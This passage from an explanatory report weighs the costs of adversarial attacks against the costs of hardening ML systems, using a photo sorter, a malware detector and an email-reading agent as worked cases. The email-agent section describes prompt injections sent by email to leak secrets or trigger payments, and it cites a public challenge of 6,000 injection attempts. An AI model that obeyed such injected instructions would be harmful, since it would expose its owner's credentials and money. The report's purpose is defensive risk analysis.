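| As built | $0.10 | 0.5% | $5,000 | 1 per 250 uses | Rarer than 1 per 2,000 uses |
| Hardened | $0.09 | 0.1% | $5,000 | 1 per 56 uses | Between 1 per 2,000 and 1 per 158 uses |
| Restricted | $0.06 | 0.5% | $50 | 1 per 4 uses | Between 1 per 158 and 1 per 20 uses |
| Hardened and restricted | $0.05 | 0.1% | $50 | 1 per use | Between 1 per 20 uses and 1 per use |

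If there is more than one attack per use, every version of the agent loses money and the owner should not deploy it. An agent that is worth deploying can still be the wrong choice if another version is worth more. At one attack per 300 uses, for example, the original agent is just worth deploying, but the hardened one is worth about four times as much.

### Attack rates that are unknown or changing

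Owners rarely know the attack rate, and before launch there may be nothing to measure. Raff and colleagues rate it "low" or "medium" for attackers with little or some knowledge of a model, but these ratings are their own judgement. Owners can more easily calculate the highest rate the system could tolerate, then judge whether the real rate could plausibly exceed it. If the answer is unclear, a small trial with limited permissions can provide some evidence, although it may attract few attackers.

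The rate of attacks also depends on the defence, because attackers choose profitable targets. An attack is profitable if its success rate multiplied by the gain from a success exceeds the cost of an attempt. If an email costs a tenth of a cent to send and a success brings in $1,000, the attack pays at any success rate above one in a million. Hardening that cuts the success rate from 0.5% to 0.1% wouldn't deter this attacker. If restricting the agent also limited the gain to 50 cents, the attack would lose money.

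Goodfellow gives an example in which hardening can deter attackers. Intruders try to get past face recognition at a guarded entrance by wearing specially patterned glasses. If they have to test the glasses at the entrance, each failure may lead to an arrest, so a low success rate discourages them. But if they can buy the same system and test the glasses at home, they can arrive with a pair that works. Hardening then helps mainly by reducing the number of people for whom such glasses exist.

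Preparing an attack may not take much computing. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, found that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, so the work grows only in proportion to the size of the task.

For now, some attackers have easier options than fooling a model. Raff and colleagues point out that someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis could alter the medical record instead of the scan, so hardening the model that reads the scan would prevent little harm. But as companies fix their other weaknesses, fooling the model may become the easiest attack. Owners should therefore repeat the calculation from time to time, and whenever they give a system new powers.

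### A photo sorter

Suppose a phone app sorts its user's own pictures into albums. Strangers gain almost nothing by causing it to misfile a picture, and a misfiled picture does the same harm whether or not someone caused it deliberately. If the best CIFAR-10 results carried over to this app, hardening would reduce total errors only if attackers had altered more than about one picture in 14. With no attacks, it would raise errors from 50 to 632 per 10,000 pictures.

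The owner should deploy the standard model. Ordinary errors deserve more attention, since they can do serious harm without any attacker. Raff and colleagues mention Google's image classifier, which labelled two Black people as "gorillas" and caused a public outcry. Adversarial training does not fix such errors and could make them more common by lowering clean accuracy.

The decision could change if the company used the same classifier to block prohibited pictures. Some users would then want to fool it, and each success could do far more harm than a misfiled photograph.

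### A malware detector

Determined attackers can often practise on a copy of an email attachment detector. Suppose that 1% of attachments are malicious files designed to evade it, and that missing one does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error. This report has no comparable figures for malware, so the calculation uses the CIFAR-10 figures as an illustration. With those figures, hardening reduces total harm if more than 0.08% of attachments are designed to evade the detector, so at 1% it is clearly worthwhile.

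For every million attachments, hardening would stop about 7,400 attacks and add about 57,600 ordinary errors. In this example, the attacks it stops would have cost nearly 13 times as much as the errors it adds. But if many of those errors are false alarms, staff may start to ignore the detector or switch it off. The cost per error therefore isn't constant, and a company might have to keep the loss of accuracy well below what the formula allows.

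Attackers also won't limit themselves to the changes used in training. Under the same assumptions, hardening would still be worthwhile if it stopped at least 5.8% of real attacks. Testing the hardened model on freely rewritten malware can show whether it does.

If the detector adds to existing protection, there is little reason not to deploy it. A malicious file that gets past it would have reached the employee anyway, so the extra loss, L, is close to zero. L is higher if the detector replaces something better or makes people careless. Goodfellow describes a similar problem with fake-image detectors, where an attacker needs only one fake that passes, and people may trust that fake more because it passed.

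### An email agent

Of the three, the agent that reads strangers' messages and can act on them is the hardest to justify deploying, because attackers can try prompt injections with little effort and reuse the ones that work.

Evidence from a live test looks encouraging. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to try to make his test assistant leak a secret by emailing it. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6 and had instructions never to reveal credentials in response to an email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded.

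With no successes in 6,000 independent attempts, the success rate is probably below 0.05%. At that rate, the original agent in the example above could tolerate one attack every 25 uses. But this assumes that future attackers will be no better than the participants. Willison considers the result a sign of real progress in training, but still recommends against deployment where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

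If an attacker sends only injections that have already worked in private tests, the success rate could be closer to 50%. The original agent could then tolerate only one attack per 25,000 uses, or one malicious email in 1.25 million if it reads 50 emails per use. An owner can't reasonably count on attacks being that rare when phishing campaigns already involve more than a million emails.

The restricted agent could tolerate one such attack per 417 uses, or one in about 21,000 emails. This rate is more realistic, but the owner still needs evidence that attacks are that rare. Without it, the owner could remove more permissions until the agent only summarises messages, and require staff to confirm any change of payment details by phone. The version that can send private messages and make payments on its own should not be deployed.

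Reused attacks can also cause many losses at once, which averages can hide. If one injection works on 500 users in a day and costs $5,000 each time, the total is $2.5 million. A company might be able to pay for these losses over ten years but go bankrupt if they all came in one day. The owner therefore also has to limit losses on the worst plausible day, for example by capping payments or having a way to switch off the agent everywhere.

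### Harms that money does not measure

The calculation may work even when a harm has no sensible price, because the break-even formula for hardening uses only the ratio between c_n and c_a. If a diagnostic model's ordinary errors and successful attacks both lead to missed cancers, the owner can treat them as equally harmful and choose the model that misses fewer cancers. The owner can decide whether to deploy the model in the same way if the alternative is a doctor who also misses some cancers.

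Comparing the options is much harder when the benefits and harms differ in kind or fall on different people. Saving a million users ten cents each adds up to $100,000, but that doesn't justify a wrongful arrest just because a court might award less in compensation. In such cases, the owner can set a limit on the harm before considering the savings, and reject any design that might exceed it. The people at risk should have a say in that limit, since the owner benefits from setting it too high.
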